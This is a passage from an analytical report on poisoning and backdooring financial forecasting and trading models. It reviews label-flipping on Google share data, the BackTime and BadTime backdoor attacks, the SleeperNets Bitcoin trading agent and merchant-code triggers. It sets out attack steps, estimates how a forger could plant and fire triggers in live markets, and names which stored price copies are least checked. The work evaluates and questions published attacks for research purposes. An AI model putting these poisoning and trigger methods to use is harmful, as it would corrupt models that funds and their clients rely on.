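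Adjustment errors change this weight less. Missing a $0.60 dividend on a $30 share changes one return by 2 percentage points and typically moves the weight by about 0.01. Missing a two-for-one split creates a false one-day loss of half the share's value. That would shrink any real weight to about a twentieth of its size, but the error would be hard to overlook. Unlike an edit to a single closing price, however, a false adjustment factor can change the share's total return over the year. A 2 percent error in the factor raises or lowers that return by about 2 percentage points, though at this volatility chance alone moves it by about 16 points.

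All of these figures are for a simplified case in which returns follow a bell curve and the model has only one weight. Real returns include more extreme days, which would give a forger somewhat better days to choose from and make the honest weight less certain. Extreme days can also mislead. Montañés and Ruiz found that several past daily returns on the IBEX 35, the main index of Spanish shares, appeared to help predict later ones when measured in the ordinary way, but none did when measured with a method that limits the influence of extreme values. In a model with *d* weights, a false price disturbs up to *d* + 2 rows, because it changes two neighbouring returns, and there is no simple formula for what a neural network would learn from the same edits.

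### The same error without a forger

Financial economists have known about the false reversal for decades, because ordinary trading produces it. Dealers buy at one price, the bid, and sell at a slightly higher one, the ask. The last trade of the day may happen at either, so closing prices bounce between them even when a share's value has not changed. *A Simple Implicit Measure of the Effective Bid-Ask Spread* (Roll, 1984) shows that if the gap between bid and ask is *s*, the average product of neighbouring price changes is −*s*²/4. Each recorded price misses the true value by half the spread, so *e* = *s*/2 and this result matches the −*e*² of the forged price. With no news, the weight would be −0.5. In practice it is much closer to zero, because news accounts for most of the variation in prices.

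Roll rearranged the formula to estimate spreads from prices alone. For American shares between 1963 and 1982, the average estimate was 0.298 percent from daily returns and 1.74 percent from weekly ones. The two should have agreed, and Roll took the difference as a sign that the markets were not perfectly efficient or that expected returns shifted over short periods. The formula would give a spread of about 0.57 percent for Calder's year with five forged prices. An analyst who noticed the false reversal could easily attribute it to the cost of trading a small company's shares.

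*Sensitivity Analysis of Error-Contaminated Time Series Data under Autoregressive Models* (2020) shows that random errors pull the weight in a one-weight model towards zero when they fall directly on the model's values. Errors in prices can instead look like reversals in returns, because each price enters two returns with opposite signs. The same false number can therefore weaken a real pattern in one model and create a false one in another, depending on how the builder prepared the data.

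Noisy prices also distort average returns. If Calder's true price stays at $50 but one close is recorded as $52, the percentage returns are +4.00% and −3.85%. They average 0.08% a day, although the price ends where it began. Logarithmic returns avoid this problem, but many studies average percentage returns. In *Biases in Computed Returns* (1983), Blume and Stambaugh examined how this bias affected estimates of the size effect, the apparent tendency of small companies' shares to earn more than large ones'. When they used buy-and-hold portfolios, which largely avoid the bias, the effect over the full year was half as large as earlier studies had reported.

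Thirty years later, Asparouhova, Bessembinder and Kalcheva (2013) found in *Noisy Prices and Inference Regarding Returns* that the problem extended to regressions that relate returns to companies' characteristics. In monthly American data from CRSP, the bias in the estimates for company size and share price was at least half as large as the estimates corrected for noise. *Liquidity biases in asset pricing tests* reports a similar upward bias in the extra return that investors seem to earn on hard-to-trade shares. The bias persisted on the main American exchanges even after they began quoting prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar, which should have reduced the noise by narrowing the price steps.

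These errors matter because they are larger for small and rarely traded shares. Equal noise would raise every share's average return by the same amount and leave comparisons between shares unchanged, but uneven noise can make a model that ranks shares treat a false difference in returns as real. A forger could exploit this by adding random errors to the prices of a chosen group of shares. Errors with a standard deviation of 2 percent in month-end prices would raise the group's average percentage return by about 0.04 percentage points a month, or half a point a year. That is a small increase for so many false prices, and it would not appear in a model trained on logarithmic returns.

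## An experiment with swapped buy and sell labels

We can work out how a false value affects a model with one weight in a few lines of algebra, but we need an experiment to find out how a neural network responds. The published experiment closest to poisoning price history is the label-swapping test that Gallagher and colleagues ran on Google's shares.

Their method, label flipping, changes some of the answers in a training set but none of the examples. The harm depends heavily on which answers the attacker changes. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, trained a classifier on 100 artificial points from two groups. With correct labels, it misclassified 3.2 percent of new points. Swapping 20 labels at random raised the error to 4.0 percent, but swapping 20 well-chosen ones raised it to 32.4 percent. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching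 the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, also found that chosen swaps did more damage than the same number of random ones. Their attacker could see the model and choose new swaps at every round of training, which someone altering a stored file could not do.

### How the experiment worked

Gallagher and colleagues got Google's daily stock prices for 2006 to 2018 from Kaggle, a dataset-sharing website. They presumably computed the "buy" and "sell" labels from the prices, because what appears to be the same dataset, *Stock data from 2006-1-1 to 2018-1-1*, has dates, prices and volumes but no such labels.

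The experiment used a small convolutional network to make the 14-day "buy" and "sell" calls. The network detects local patterns by sliding filters, each covering three neighbouring values, along each 30-day window. The layers listed in the paper add up to about 22,000 parameters, while the nine training years, 2006 to 2014, yield about 2,200 windows. With about ten parameters per training example, the network can easily fit chance patterns in the training data.

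The attack had five steps:

1. Train a clean model on the correct labels.
2. Simulate trades on the training windows and record the profit or loss from each.
3. Sort the windows from least to most profitable.
4. Swap the labels of the least profitable 10 percent, or about 220 windows, so that "buy" becomes "sell" and "sell" becomes "buy".
5. Train a new model on the altered set.

The researchers chose 10 percent because roughly that share of windows lost disproportionate amounts of money. The attacker needs access to the prepared training set and a copy of the clean model. Gallagher and colleagues suggest that a malicious employee or a network intruder might have both.

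In simulated trading on the later prices, the clean model made $2,748 and the poisoned model lost $915. The loss, the error score that training tries to reduce, rose from 2.65 to 5.8. Accuracy fell only slightly, as did the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure that is harder to inflate when one label is more common than the other.

Zeng and colleagues describe this experiment inaccurately in their survey. They write that it also used futures returns and that the swaps increased losses by more than 130 percent. Gallagher and colleagues used only Google's shares, and the 130 percent figure seems to refer to the 133 percent fall in profit.

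### Why profit fell and accuracy did not

Accuracy counts every call equally, but profit depends on how far the price moves. Suppose a retrained model gets a $2 move right that it used to get wrong, and a $40 move wrong that it used to get right. Its accuracy stays the same, but its profit falls by $76, because a $2 loss becomes a $2 gain and a $40 gain becomes a $40 loss. Gallagher and colleagues give the same explanation, and add that they had chosen windows based on the money lost on them. A fund that monitored only accuracy could miss this kind of damage.

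The loss function measures how much confidence the model placed in the correct label. The score for each forecast is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that label. Gallagher and colleagues do not state whether they averaged these scores or added them up, but they used the PyTorch software library, whose *BCELoss* function averages by default. A total of 2.65 over the roughly 700 test windows would also be implausible for share prices, because it would mean that the model typically gave the correct label a probability above 99 percent.

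By this measure, the clean model's average score of 2.65 is much worse than a coin toss. Answering "50 percent" every day would score 0.693. A score of 2.65 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 7 percent, and 5.8 corresponds to 0.3 percent.

The model could still have made money if it was far too confident but right more often than wrong. A model that was right with near certainty 55 percent of the time, and gave the right answer a probability of 0.3 percent otherwise, would have a loss of about 2.6. More confidence in the same wrong forecasts would raise the loss without changing the model's accuracy or trades. PyTorch caps the penalty for one forecast at about 100, so 22 completely confident mistakes among the 700 forecasts could account for the whole rise from 2.65 to 5.8.

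### How much of the change came from the attack

Gallagher and colleagues report one clean model and one poisoned model for this attack, and they don't report how much the loss varies between training runs. Another result in the same paper suggests that it varies a lot. For their deployment-time attacks, they trained the same network on unaltered data and got a loss of 4.95, compared with 2.65 for the clean model here. They attribute the difference to the random parameters from which training starts. The two clean models therefore differed by 2.3, while the poisoned model's loss was 3.15 higher than that of the clean model here. Measured against the other clean model, the attack would have added only 0.85.

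The profits are harder to judge because the paper does not give the size of each trade or mention trading costs. Macrotrends' *Alphabet*, a price history for Google's parent company, shows the shares rising from about $527 at the start of 2015 to $1,048 at the end of 2017, before adjustment for a later split. Each day's price change counts in 14 overlapping trades, so if the simulation traded one share for each window, always buying would have made roughly $7,000, more than twice what the clean model earned.

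Luck could also produce large differences in profit. Gallagher and colleagues' figures imply that Google's daily price change had a standard deviation of about $5.20. If a model with no skill picked "buy" or "sell" at random and kept each choice for 14 days, its final profit would have a standard deviation of around $1,600. The difference in profit between two such models would have a standard deviation of about $2,200. The reported difference of $3,663 is suggestive, but it could still be due to chance. The experiment did not include repeated training or a comparison with randomly swapped labels, which would both be needed to separate the attack's effect from luck.

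The choice of windows is also a problem. The clean model loses most when it predicts "buy" before a large fall or "sell" before a large rise. Before a large fall the correct label is "sell", and swapping it gives "buy", which the clean model had already predicted. Most of the altered labels therefore match the clean model's mistakes. Training on them should produce a similar model that makes the same errors with more confidence. That would explain why the loss rose while accuracy barely changed, but not why the profit fell so much.

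Xiao and colleagues chose their swaps on nearly the opposite principle, looking for labels that the clean model would fit badly after swapping but a retrained model could fit well. They also warned that choosing swaps using only the current model is ineffective, because each swap can change the resulting model. Gallagher and colleagues cite this work and describe their own attack in similar terms, even though their selection rule favours labels that the clean model already gets wrong. A better choice of labels might do more harm than they found.

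### What a swapped label would cost in prices

The experiment left every price accurate, which is its main limitation as evidence about poisoned price history. To swap a label, an attacker who can edit only prices must change one or both of the closing prices that the label compares.

Suppose Calder Freight closed at $55 one day in April and at $50 fourteen trading days later, which makes the first day's label "sell". Someone with access to the label file can change that one word to "buy". Someone who could only change prices would have to raise the later close by just over 10 percent, lower the earlier one by just over 9 percent, or move both to around $52.50. Each option adds false jumps of roughly 5 to 10 percent to the record of a share that usually moves about 1 percent a day. Each false close also appears in up to 30 input windows and helps determine a second label.

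A sudden fall is even harder to hide. If Calder traded at $55 for weeks, dropped to $50 in one day and stayed there, the 14 windows that end just before the drop would all have the label "sell". To turn them into "buy" labels, the forger would have to raise 14 closes, starting on the day of the drop, to just over $55. But this only postpones the drop by 14 trading days. The 14 windows that end on the altered days now come before the fall to $50, so they become "sell" examples instead.

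Swapping a label takes a much smaller edit when the two closes it compares are nearly equal. If Calder slipped from $50.00 to $49.95, raising the later close by six cents would swap the label. When daily returns have a standard deviation of 1 percent, about a tenth of 14-day moves are smaller than half a percent in either direction. A forger could therefore swap about a tenth of Calder's labels, the same share as in the Google experiment, by changing one close per label by at most about half a percent. Some edits would also swap a neighbouring label by accident.

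Those easy swaps affect the windows with the least money at stake, whereas Gallagher and colleagues swapped labels on the windows with the largest losses, so their result is a poor guide to what a price forger could achieve by changing labels. False prices might do more harm as inputs than through the labels, as they did in the one-weight model, but the Google experiment did not test that.

Direct swaps are more realistic when a firm stores labels separately from prices. The firm might save a finished set of price windows and labels to avoid preparing it again for each training run. Swaps in labels computed from prices last only until someone computes the labels again, so a firm that rebuilds its training set every month would erase them without knowing they were there. In other cases people supply the labels, for example by marking patterns on charts, and nobody can check those labels by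 rerunning a formula. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) considers a similar arrangement for pictures, in which crowd workers provide the labels and an attacker can corrupt only those.

### Random swaps in insurance claims

No formula can recompute the fraud labels on insurance claims. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) randomly swapped labels in a dataset of one million claims and trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on the data. If swapping 5 percent of labels really cut recall, the share of frauds caught, from 88 percent to 47 percent, an attacker could do serious damage without a copy of the model or a method for choosing which labels to swap.

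The other figures in the paper cast doubt on that result because they cannot all be true of the same test data. Kure and colleagues report that the poisoned model wrongly flagged 2.8 percent of honest claims and classified 74.5 percent of all claims correctly. With recall at 47 percent, those figures imply that about 45 percent of the claims were fraudulent. They also report that 38 percent of the claims the model flagged were fraudulent, which requires a fraud rate of about 3.5 percent.

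The paper is also unclear about whether the swaps covered 5 percent of all labels or 5 percent of the fraud labels. At a fraud rate of 3.5 percent, swapping 5 percent of all labels would mark about 48,000 honest claims as frauds and leave about 33,000 real frauds correctly labeled. That could plausibly ruin a fraud detector, because most of the claims labeled as frauds would be honest. Swapping 5 percent of the fraud labels alone would alter fewer than 2,000 of the million records. "Buy" and "sell" labels are usually much closer to an even split, so randomly swapping 5 percent of them would leave about 95 percent of the labels in each class correct.

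Random swaps have done little harm to random forests trained on more balanced data. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, swapped between 5 and 20 percent of the labels in two sets of pictures, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, each with ten classes. The random forest always lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, while logistic regression, a simpler model, lost up to seven.

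When Xiao and colleagues tested random and deliberately chosen label swaps on the same data, the chosen ones did far more harm. Zeng and colleagues conclude from the Google and insurance experiments that random swaps can do comparable damage, but those experiments used different data, models and measures, so their results cannot be compared this way.

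## Hidden triggers planted in forecasting and trading models

The swapped labels in the Google experiment could affect a model's predictions on any day, but a backdoor acts only when its trigger appears, so a fund could test a model for months and find nothing wrong. Researchers have planted backdoors in models that forecast traffic, weather, electricity use and exchange rates, and in a program that trades Bitcoin. None of these experiments required anyone to produce the trigger by moving a real price.

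### How BackTime plants a backdoor

Lin and colleagues call their method BackTime and describe it as the first backdoor attack on models that forecast several related series at once. *TimeGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, also credits them with the first attack on forecasting models. In BackTime, the attacker edits the training data without needing to know which model the victim will train on it.

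One of their main tests used PEMS03, a record of traffic flow from 358 road sensors in California at five-minute intervals. The models read the past hour, or 12 readings from each sensor, and forecast the next hour. The attack works as follows:

1. Train a substitute forecasting model on the clean data and measure its error at every moment in the record.
2. Choose the 3 percent of moments at which it forecast worst.
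3. At each of these moments, overwrite four readings with the trigger and the next seven with the target pattern, in 30 percent of the series.
4. Train the substitute on the altered data, then adjust the triggers so that its forecasts move closer to the target pattern. Repeat both parts many times.
5. Leave the final version of the data for the victim to train on.

The second step comes from a preliminary experiment in which Lin and colleagues sorted the moments into ten groups by the size of the clean model's error and planted the same simple trigger in one group at a time. The attack worked best in the group with the largest errors. In a price history, the worst-forecast moments would mostly be sudden jumps, such as a crash or a surprise profit warning, so a forger who followed this rule would be overwriting the days that people are most likely to remember.

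A small neural network computes a new trigger for each moment from the six readings before it. It uses only past readings because the attacker must later produce triggers in live data, where the future is unknown. Lin and colleagues limited the trigger to 0.2 standard deviations of the training data and the target pattern to 0.4. They also penalised triggers whose ups and downs did not cancel out, so that the result would look like ordinary jitter.

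These limits could allow very different price changes depending on whether a model is trained on prices or returns. If Calder Freight's closing price had a standard deviation of $10 over ten years, a limit of 0.2 standard deviations would be $2, or 4 percent of a $50 share. For a model trained on daily returns with a standard deviation of 1 percent, the same limit would be 0.2 percentage points.

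The attack also changes more than 3 percent of the record because each insertion covers 11 readings. It can alter up to a third of the time points in each affected series, or about a tenth of all the values in the dataset. In Calder's 2,500 daily closes, 3 percent would mean 75 insertions and up to 825 false prices.

### How much the tuned trigger adds

Lin and colleagues measured success by the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the gap between the model's forecast and the target pattern, so a lower MAE means a stronger attack. The table gives their results for three victim models on PEMS03, in the data's original units of traffic flow.

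| Victim model | No attack | Random triggers | BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 28.63 | 29.30 | 20.83 |
| FEDformer | 39.86 | 15.70 | 14.05 |
| Autoformer | 38.38 | 20.98 | 17.68 |
| Average | 35.62 | 21.99 | 17.52 |

On average, BackTime halved the error against the target pattern, while the error on clean inputs rose only from 17.27 to 18.23. Random triggers, which used one arbitrary shape at randomly chosen moments, achieved three quarters of BackTime's improvement. On the other four datasets, they achieved about 30 to 90 percent of it. Repeatedly planting an untuned trigger before the target pattern was often enough to produce most of the effect.

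The results behind these averages differed widely between models. Random triggers had no effect on TimesNet but worked almost as well as BackTime on FEDformer. BackTime's best result was also on FEDformer, the same design as the substitute model that Lin and colleagues used to tune the triggers.

The "no attack" column is a weak baseline because it comes from clean models given inputs without triggers. A trigger replaces the last four readings with values close to the reading just before them, and the target pattern starts from that same level. Even a clean model might forecast something nearer the target when given those four flattened values. Lin and colleagues gave a clean model altered inputs when choosing which moments to attack, but their main results omit this comparison, so some of the apparent success may not come from the backdoor.

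Oddly, the poisoned models had a lower error on clean weather data than the clean models did (8.43 against 12.75). Overwriting the hardest moments may have removed outliers that were harming the training, or the gap may come from variation between training runs, since each figure averages only three.

Three of the five datasets used to test BackTime record traffic, one records weather and one records the condition of electrical transformers. Traffic has a strong daily rhythm that a model can learn and a backdoor must override. Daily share returns have almost no pattern, so a sharp rise that always followed the same five-day sequence of returns might be the clearest regularity in the whole record. In that respect, prices could be easier to poison than traffic, although nobody appears to have tested BackTime on share prices.

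### Longer forecasts and exchange rates

A short trigger loses influence when a model forecasts far ahead. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack from forecasts of 12 steps to 720. It spread the trigger over the series that most influence the target, and placed each piece at the delay where its series best predicts the target. Temperature, for example, can affect electricity demand several hours later. It also changed the training procedure so that thousands of clean examples would not outweigh a few poisoned ones.

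Across six models and seven datasets, with 96-step forecasts, BadTime reduced the average error against the target pattern to 0.288, compared with 0.673 for BackTime. These errors are in standard deviations of each series. The error on clean inputs rose by less than 1 percent. In a 720-step test with one model on one electricity dataset, the error against the target pattern was 0.505, compared with 0.960 for a clean model.

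The comparison with BackTime is uneven because the two attackers have different powers. Xiang and colleagues assume that the victim sends its data to an outside training service that the attacker controls. This attacker can change the training procedure as well as the data, unlike someone who can only edit a price history.

One of the seven datasets contains market prices, specifically the daily exchange rates of eight currencies against the dollar from 1990 to 2016. Averaged over the six models, the error against the target pattern was about 0.55 without an attack, 0.51 with BackTime and 0.20 with BadTime. A backdoor can therefore work in a model trained on real market prices, at least when the attacker runs the training. BackTime's small effect suggests that its results on traffic data may not apply to market prices, although Xiang and colleagues tested it on forecasts eight times longer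 than those it was designed for.

Their attacker also wrote the trigger directly into the model's input, overwriting 14 consecutive days of rates in each of two currencies. The penalty that keeps the trigger smooth applies only to jumps of more than 0.8 standard deviations from one day to the next. For a currency worth about $1.50 with a long-run standard deviation of 15 cents, that would allow a jump of 12 cents, or 8 percent, in a day. Two anomaly detectors did little better than chance at finding the triggers in the exchange rates, so the actual jumps may have been much smaller. Even so, making two currencies follow a set path for almost three weeks is far harder than changing numbers in a file.

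BackTime's target pattern must begin as soon as the trigger ends. In *Beyond Immediate Activation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed an attack that can delay the target pattern by a different amount in each series. Like BackTime, the attack needs access only to the training data. They suggest that an attacker might want a model to predict a share-price rise several days ahead, but they tested the attack only on traffic, weather and electricity data.

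Liu and colleagues also reran BackTime for comparison. Its error on PEMS03 was 22.04, barely better than the 23.26 for random triggers, and its error on weather data was 23.22, much worse than the 13.42 for random ones. The new method, using the better version for each dataset, had errors of 17.21 on PEMS03 and 3.48 on weather data. The test differed from the original experiment. It used varying delays, which BackTime was not built to handle, and it put the random triggers at the hard-to-forecast moments that BackTime selects, whereas Lin and colleagues had placed theirs at random. The comparison with random triggers still adds to the doubt about how much a trigger's tuned shape contributes.

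*Mind the Intention* (2026) presents an attack on models whose forecasts guide the operation of local power networks. The attack aims to disrupt the network through the decisions that follow a false forecast. An attack on a trading model must similarly turn a false forecast into a trade, because even a large forecasting error earns the attacker nothing if the fund does not act on it.

### Models that arrive already trained

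A firm may start from a model that someone else trained on a huge collection of data. *Mind the Intention* describes an earlier attack, BackTransfer, that used triangular waves as triggers in pre-trained models. Xiang and colleagues note that the backdoor survived when users adapted those models to new tasks. However, the models classified time series rather than forecasting them. *Mind the Intention* does not cover forecasters built on language models.

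Kronos, the market model by Shi and colleagues, would be an obvious one to test because anyone can download it, but there appears to be no published backdoor attack on it.

An attacker could try to poison the 12 billion bars that Shi and colleagues used before the model is trained on them. At BackTime's rate, that would take 360 million insertions. If a roughly fixed number of examples were enough, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, a few hundred might work. No experiment has shown which estimate is closer for market data. Shi and colleagues removed stretches of data with abnormal price spikes or long periods of inactivity before training. This would catch a crude target pattern but probably not a week of small rises.

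A simpler attack would be to download the finished model, train it further on examples with triggers, and publish the altered copy under a similar name. This requires no access to anyone's price history. As in BadTime, the attacker controls the training. The attack succeeds only if a firm uses the altered copy by mistake.

Kronos converts each price bar into one of about a million codes, then predicts the next code much as a language model predicts the next word. A sequence of rare codes could act like the trigger phrases in the language experiments. However, each code summarises six numbers, the usual five in a bar and the money that changed hands. To produce a chosen code in the live market, an attacker would have to get all six close enough to the right values.

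### A trading agent that bets against Bitcoin

Some trading programs choose trades without a separate price forecast. Reinforcement learning trains such a program, called an agent, by letting it try actions and rewarding the ones that turn out well. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) planted backdoors in agents for six tasks, including video games, simulated driving and trading Bitcoin.

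Rathbun and colleagues assume the attacker has broken into the computer on which the agent is training. After each practice run, the attacker picks a few moments, adds the trigger to what the agent saw, and rewrites the reward so that the agent gets a bonus if it took the attacker's chosen action and a penalty if it did not. The attacker also adjusts the rewards to cancel any effect on what the agent learns about ordinary situations. The researchers proved that, in an idealised version of the attack, an agent does best by taking the chosen action whenever it sees the trigger and otherwise behaving as if nobody had interfered.

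The trading agent received Bitcoin's daily prices and volumes from the boom between 2020 and 2024. The attacker wanted it to bet everything on a price fall. In the main results, which average three training runs, the agent did so every time the trigger appeared, and its normal trading earned at least as much as an unpoisoned agent's. The attacker started with a limit of 0.005 percent of the agent's observations and stopped poisoning whenever the success rate reached 100 percent, which reduced the poisoned share to 0.0006 percent. In one other setting, the average success rate was only 66.7 percent, and the reported spread is consistent with two runs that succeeded completely and one that failed completely.

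This is the strongest published result for a trading model, but it doesn't show that false prices could do the same. Rathbun and colleagues added an extra yes-or-no input to the agent's data and used it as the trigger. They explain that if they had altered a price or volume instead, betting on a fall might have been the right response, and the test would no longer have shown a backdoor. A real fund's model has no such input, and no sequence of trades could switch it on.

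The attacker in *SleeperNets* also rewrote rewards directly. Someone who can edit only prices would have to influence rewards indirectly, since a trading agent's reward usually depends on later prices. Adding a false price fall after each planted trigger would make betting on a fall profitable during training. The false fall would be another form of BackTime's target pattern, but the *SleeperNets* experiments did not try this.

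### Triggers in bank transactions

A customer's card purchases form a sequence of merchant codes, each standing for a type of business. In *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2024) attacked models that use these codes to predict whether a customer will leave the bank, whether the customer is married, or which of two age groups the customer belongs to. They added rare codes to a tenth of the training sequences and gave those sequences the opposite label.

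One to three codes were usually enough to create a backdoor, but success varied with the model and the dataset, and some attempts failed. In a test on one dataset, a trigger needed four or five codes if they were common, but only one or two if they were rare. The most reliable version gave the attacker's answer for at least 95 percent of sequences containing the trigger, but it required control of the model itself, because Ermilova and colleagues had built a separate trigger detector into it. The clean models were right only 55 to 64 percent of the time on these questions with two possible answers.

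A trigger based on a rare merchant code is easy to produce. A customer can add the code to their account's record by buying something from that type of business, and no other customer's spending can alter that record. A trigger based on a share's closing price is harder to control because the price depends on everyone who trades the share.

### Producing the trigger in a live market

Suppose a forger has poisoned a fund's training data so that its model predicts a sharp rise in Calder's shares after five days with returns of +0.3, −0.3, +0.3, −0.3 and +0.3 percent. To use the backdoor, the forger must make those five returns happen. If good news would lift Calder by 1.2 percent on the second day, the forger has to sell enough shares to turn that into a fall of 0.3 percent. An attacker using BackTime's triggers would also have to cancel out everyone else's trading, because those triggers replace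 the real readings instead of adding a little to them.

The cost depends on how many shares it takes to move the price, which varies greatly between companies. An attacker who fails on the fourth day has still paid for the first three days of trading. With BackTime's settings, the attacker would also have to move 30 percent of the series at once, although a forger could choose to attack a single share.

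An attacker who could alter the fund's live data feed would not need to trade, and might not need a backdoor either, because the tiny changes in *Taking Over the Stock Market* worked on unpoisoned models. A backdoor would still help an attacker who knew too little about the finished model to work out those changes, or who wanted a response that did not depend on market conditions that day.

### How often chance would set it off

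Ordinary trading could also produce the pattern by chance. How often this happens depends on how closely five real returns must match the trigger before the model responds. Suppose Calder's daily returns are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percent. If each return must come within 0.25 percentage points of its intended value, the chance of a match on any one day is about 0.19. The chance of five in a row is that number to the fifth power, or about 1 in 4,200.

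The forger's returns must fall within the same tolerance. Suppose the forger can trade so that each day's return misses the intended value only by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The table compares accidental matches with the forger's chance of completing the trigger in one attempt. It assumes 250 trading days a year and, in the third column, a fund that, like Calder, follows 3,000 shares.

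| Tolerance for each return | Accidental matches in Calder | Accidental matches a year in 3,000 shares | Forger's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | One in about 1,560 years | 2 | Under 1 percent |
| 0.25 points | One in about 17 years | 180 | 31 percent |
| 0.5 points | Almost two a year | 5,000 | 94 percent |

A trigger that the forger can reliably produce will therefore often occur in the market by accident. Making the trigger longer helps only partly. With a tolerance of 0.25 points, a ten-day trigger would occur by accident about once in 23 years across all 3,000 shares, but the forger's chance of completing it would fall to 9 percent.

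Larger movements are rarer, so they make a more distinctive trigger. If the five returns alternated between rises and falls of 2 percent, an accidental match within the same tolerance would occur about once in 80 years across the 3,000 shares. But the forger would have to move the price much further to produce this pattern, and other traders would be more likely to notice. The estimate also assumes calm markets. If daily volatility doubled, accidental matches would be almost 50 times as common.

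Accidental matches also weaken the backdoor during training. Suppose the fund trains one model on ten years of data for all 3,000 shares, and the forger plants 75 triggers in Calder's record, each followed by a 5 percent rise. With a tolerance of 0.25 points, the training data would contain about 1,800 accidental matches, followed on average by no rise. A model that cannot distinguish the planted triggers from the accidental matches learns their average, a rise of only 0.2 percent. This is less than the 0.35 percent cost of buying and selling in Zhang and Li's backtest, so the fund would not trade. With a tolerance of 0.1 points, there would be only about 19 accidental matches, and the model would forecast a rise of about 4 percent.

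The forger can't directly set how closely a pattern must match the trigger. That tolerance depends on how the model generalises from the planted examples, and there may be no sharp cut-off. BackTime's triggers also change with the preceding readings, so a model trained on them may respond to many related patterns, which would make accidental matches more likely.

The BackTime, BadTime and *Beyond Immediate Activation* experiments measured the average error on clean inputs, which would barely change if those inputs occasionally set off the backdoor by chance. If one clean input in 1,000 set it off and the forecast missed by 35 units instead of 17, the average error would rise by less than 0.02. A fund would notice only if it looked at individual trades. To measure how often unaltered prices set off the backdoor, a researcher would have to run the poisoned model on a long stretch of them and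 count the times it forecast the target pattern.

Accidental triggers could even help the forger, who knows what pattern to look for. Instead of paying to create the trigger, the forger could watch all 3,000 shares, wait for the pattern to occur naturally and buy just before the fund does. At the tightest tolerance in the table, there would be about two such chances a year. There would be many more at the looser tolerances, but similar natural matches in the training data would have weakened the backdoor.

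## How false prices could enter stored records

Most published attacks on forecasting models assume that the attacker can already edit the training data, but in practice the attacker would first have to gain access to a copy of it. Each closing price is stored in many places, and people check some copies far more closely than others. There appears to be no documented case of anyone falsifying stored prices to mislead a trading model, but accidents, revisions and an alleged fraud show which financial records can change without their users noticing.

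### Who can write to each copy

When Calder Freight closes at $50.00, the exchange records the price first. In the United States, a consolidated feed then merges trades from all the exchanges into one stream. A data vendor stores the price and later adjusts it for splits and dividends. The fund loads the vendor's figures into its own database, and a researcher exports ten years of them to a file for training a model. Arrangements vary, but the table shows what is usual at each step.

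| Copy | Who can write to it | Firms an error would reach | Who might compare it with another copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange's record | The trading system, and staff who cancel or correct trades | Everyone who uses the price | Brokers on both sides of each trade |
| Consolidated feed | The feed's operator and the exchanges that supply it | Every vendor and firm that takes the feed | Firms that also buy data directly from exchanges |
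| Vendor's history | The vendor's staff and its adjustment programs | The vendor's customers, at their next download | Customers who use a second vendor or kept an old copy |
| Fund's database | Data engineers and the programs that load new prices | One firm | Anyone who reloads the history from the vendor |
| Research copy | The researcher and anyone else with access to the file | One firm, perhaps one model | Often nobody |

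An error that enters the data close to the exchange reaches more firms, but more people also have a reason to object to it. If the exchange recorded a trade at the wrong price, the brokers on both sides would soon query it. A false price in a researcher's file might mislead only one model, but nobody else has much reason to look at it. A forger who wants to profit from one fund's trades doesn't need to deceive the whole market, so copies further from the exchange are more likely targets.

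Old prices also get less attention than new ones. Investors value their holdings at each day's close, so an error of $2 would probably bring complaints by the next morning. Few people look up a close from six years ago, yet ordinary least squares gives it the same weight as last week's. The consolidated feed mainly carries the current day's prices, so a forger needs access to a vendor's history, a fund's database or a research file to change old ones.

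An employee with permission to edit stored prices could falsify them, as could a criminal using that employee's stolen password. Vendors also rely on outsiders for notices of dividends, splits and corrections, so a false notice could lead a vendor's staff to alter the prices incorrectly.

### Test prices on public websites

On 3 July 2017, after the American markets had closed early for the Independence Day holiday, a data feed spread false prices to the public. Carrier Management (2017) reported that at about 6:30 p.m. Amazon and Microsoft appeared to have lost more than half their value, while Apple appeared to have more than doubled. WatersTechnology's *Data Error Hits Nasdaq Tech Stocks on Key Finance Websites* reported that 24 securities appeared to leap or plunge, with several of the largest companies showing the same price, $123.47.

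The false prices were test data. In a statement quoted in Finextra's *Test data blamed for wild swings in Nasdaq listed stocks*, Nasdaq said that the UTP, the consolidated feed for Nasdaq-listed shares, had distributed the data as part of its normal process and that "certain third parties improperly propagated" it. The feed carried test data every day, according to Bloomberg's *Nasdaq Stocks Show Wild Swings; Exchange Cites Third Parties* (2017), so the failure that evening was probably in how some vendors separated test data from real prices. Google, Yahoo and Bloomberg were among the providers that displayed the false prices.

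According to Nasdaq, this was an accident and nobody traded at the false prices. Nik Martin of DW reported that Nasdaq asked all the providers to go back to its official closing prices. The providers could then correct their own copies, but not files that customers had already saved. If a program had recorded Calder's close at $123.47 that evening, the stored history would show a gain of 147 percent followed by a loss of 60 percent, which is a large enough error to find easily.

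The reports also conflict. Finextra lists Apple and Microsoft among the shares that showed $123.47. Apple was trading near $144 and Microsoft near $68, so that price would have lowered Apple and raised Microsoft, the opposite of what Carrier Management described. Either one report is wrong or different sites displayed different test prices. If the sites differed, anyone who compared two of them would have seen that something was wrong, even without knowing the true price.

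### Histories that changed between downloads

The best-documented changes to financial histories happened at data vendors, although they did not involve prices. I/B/E/S, then owned by Thomson Financial, is a database of analysts' recommendations to buy, hold or sell shares. *Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) compared seven copies of it downloaded between 2000 and 2007. From one copy to the next, between 1.6 and 21.7 percent of the records for the same period had changed.

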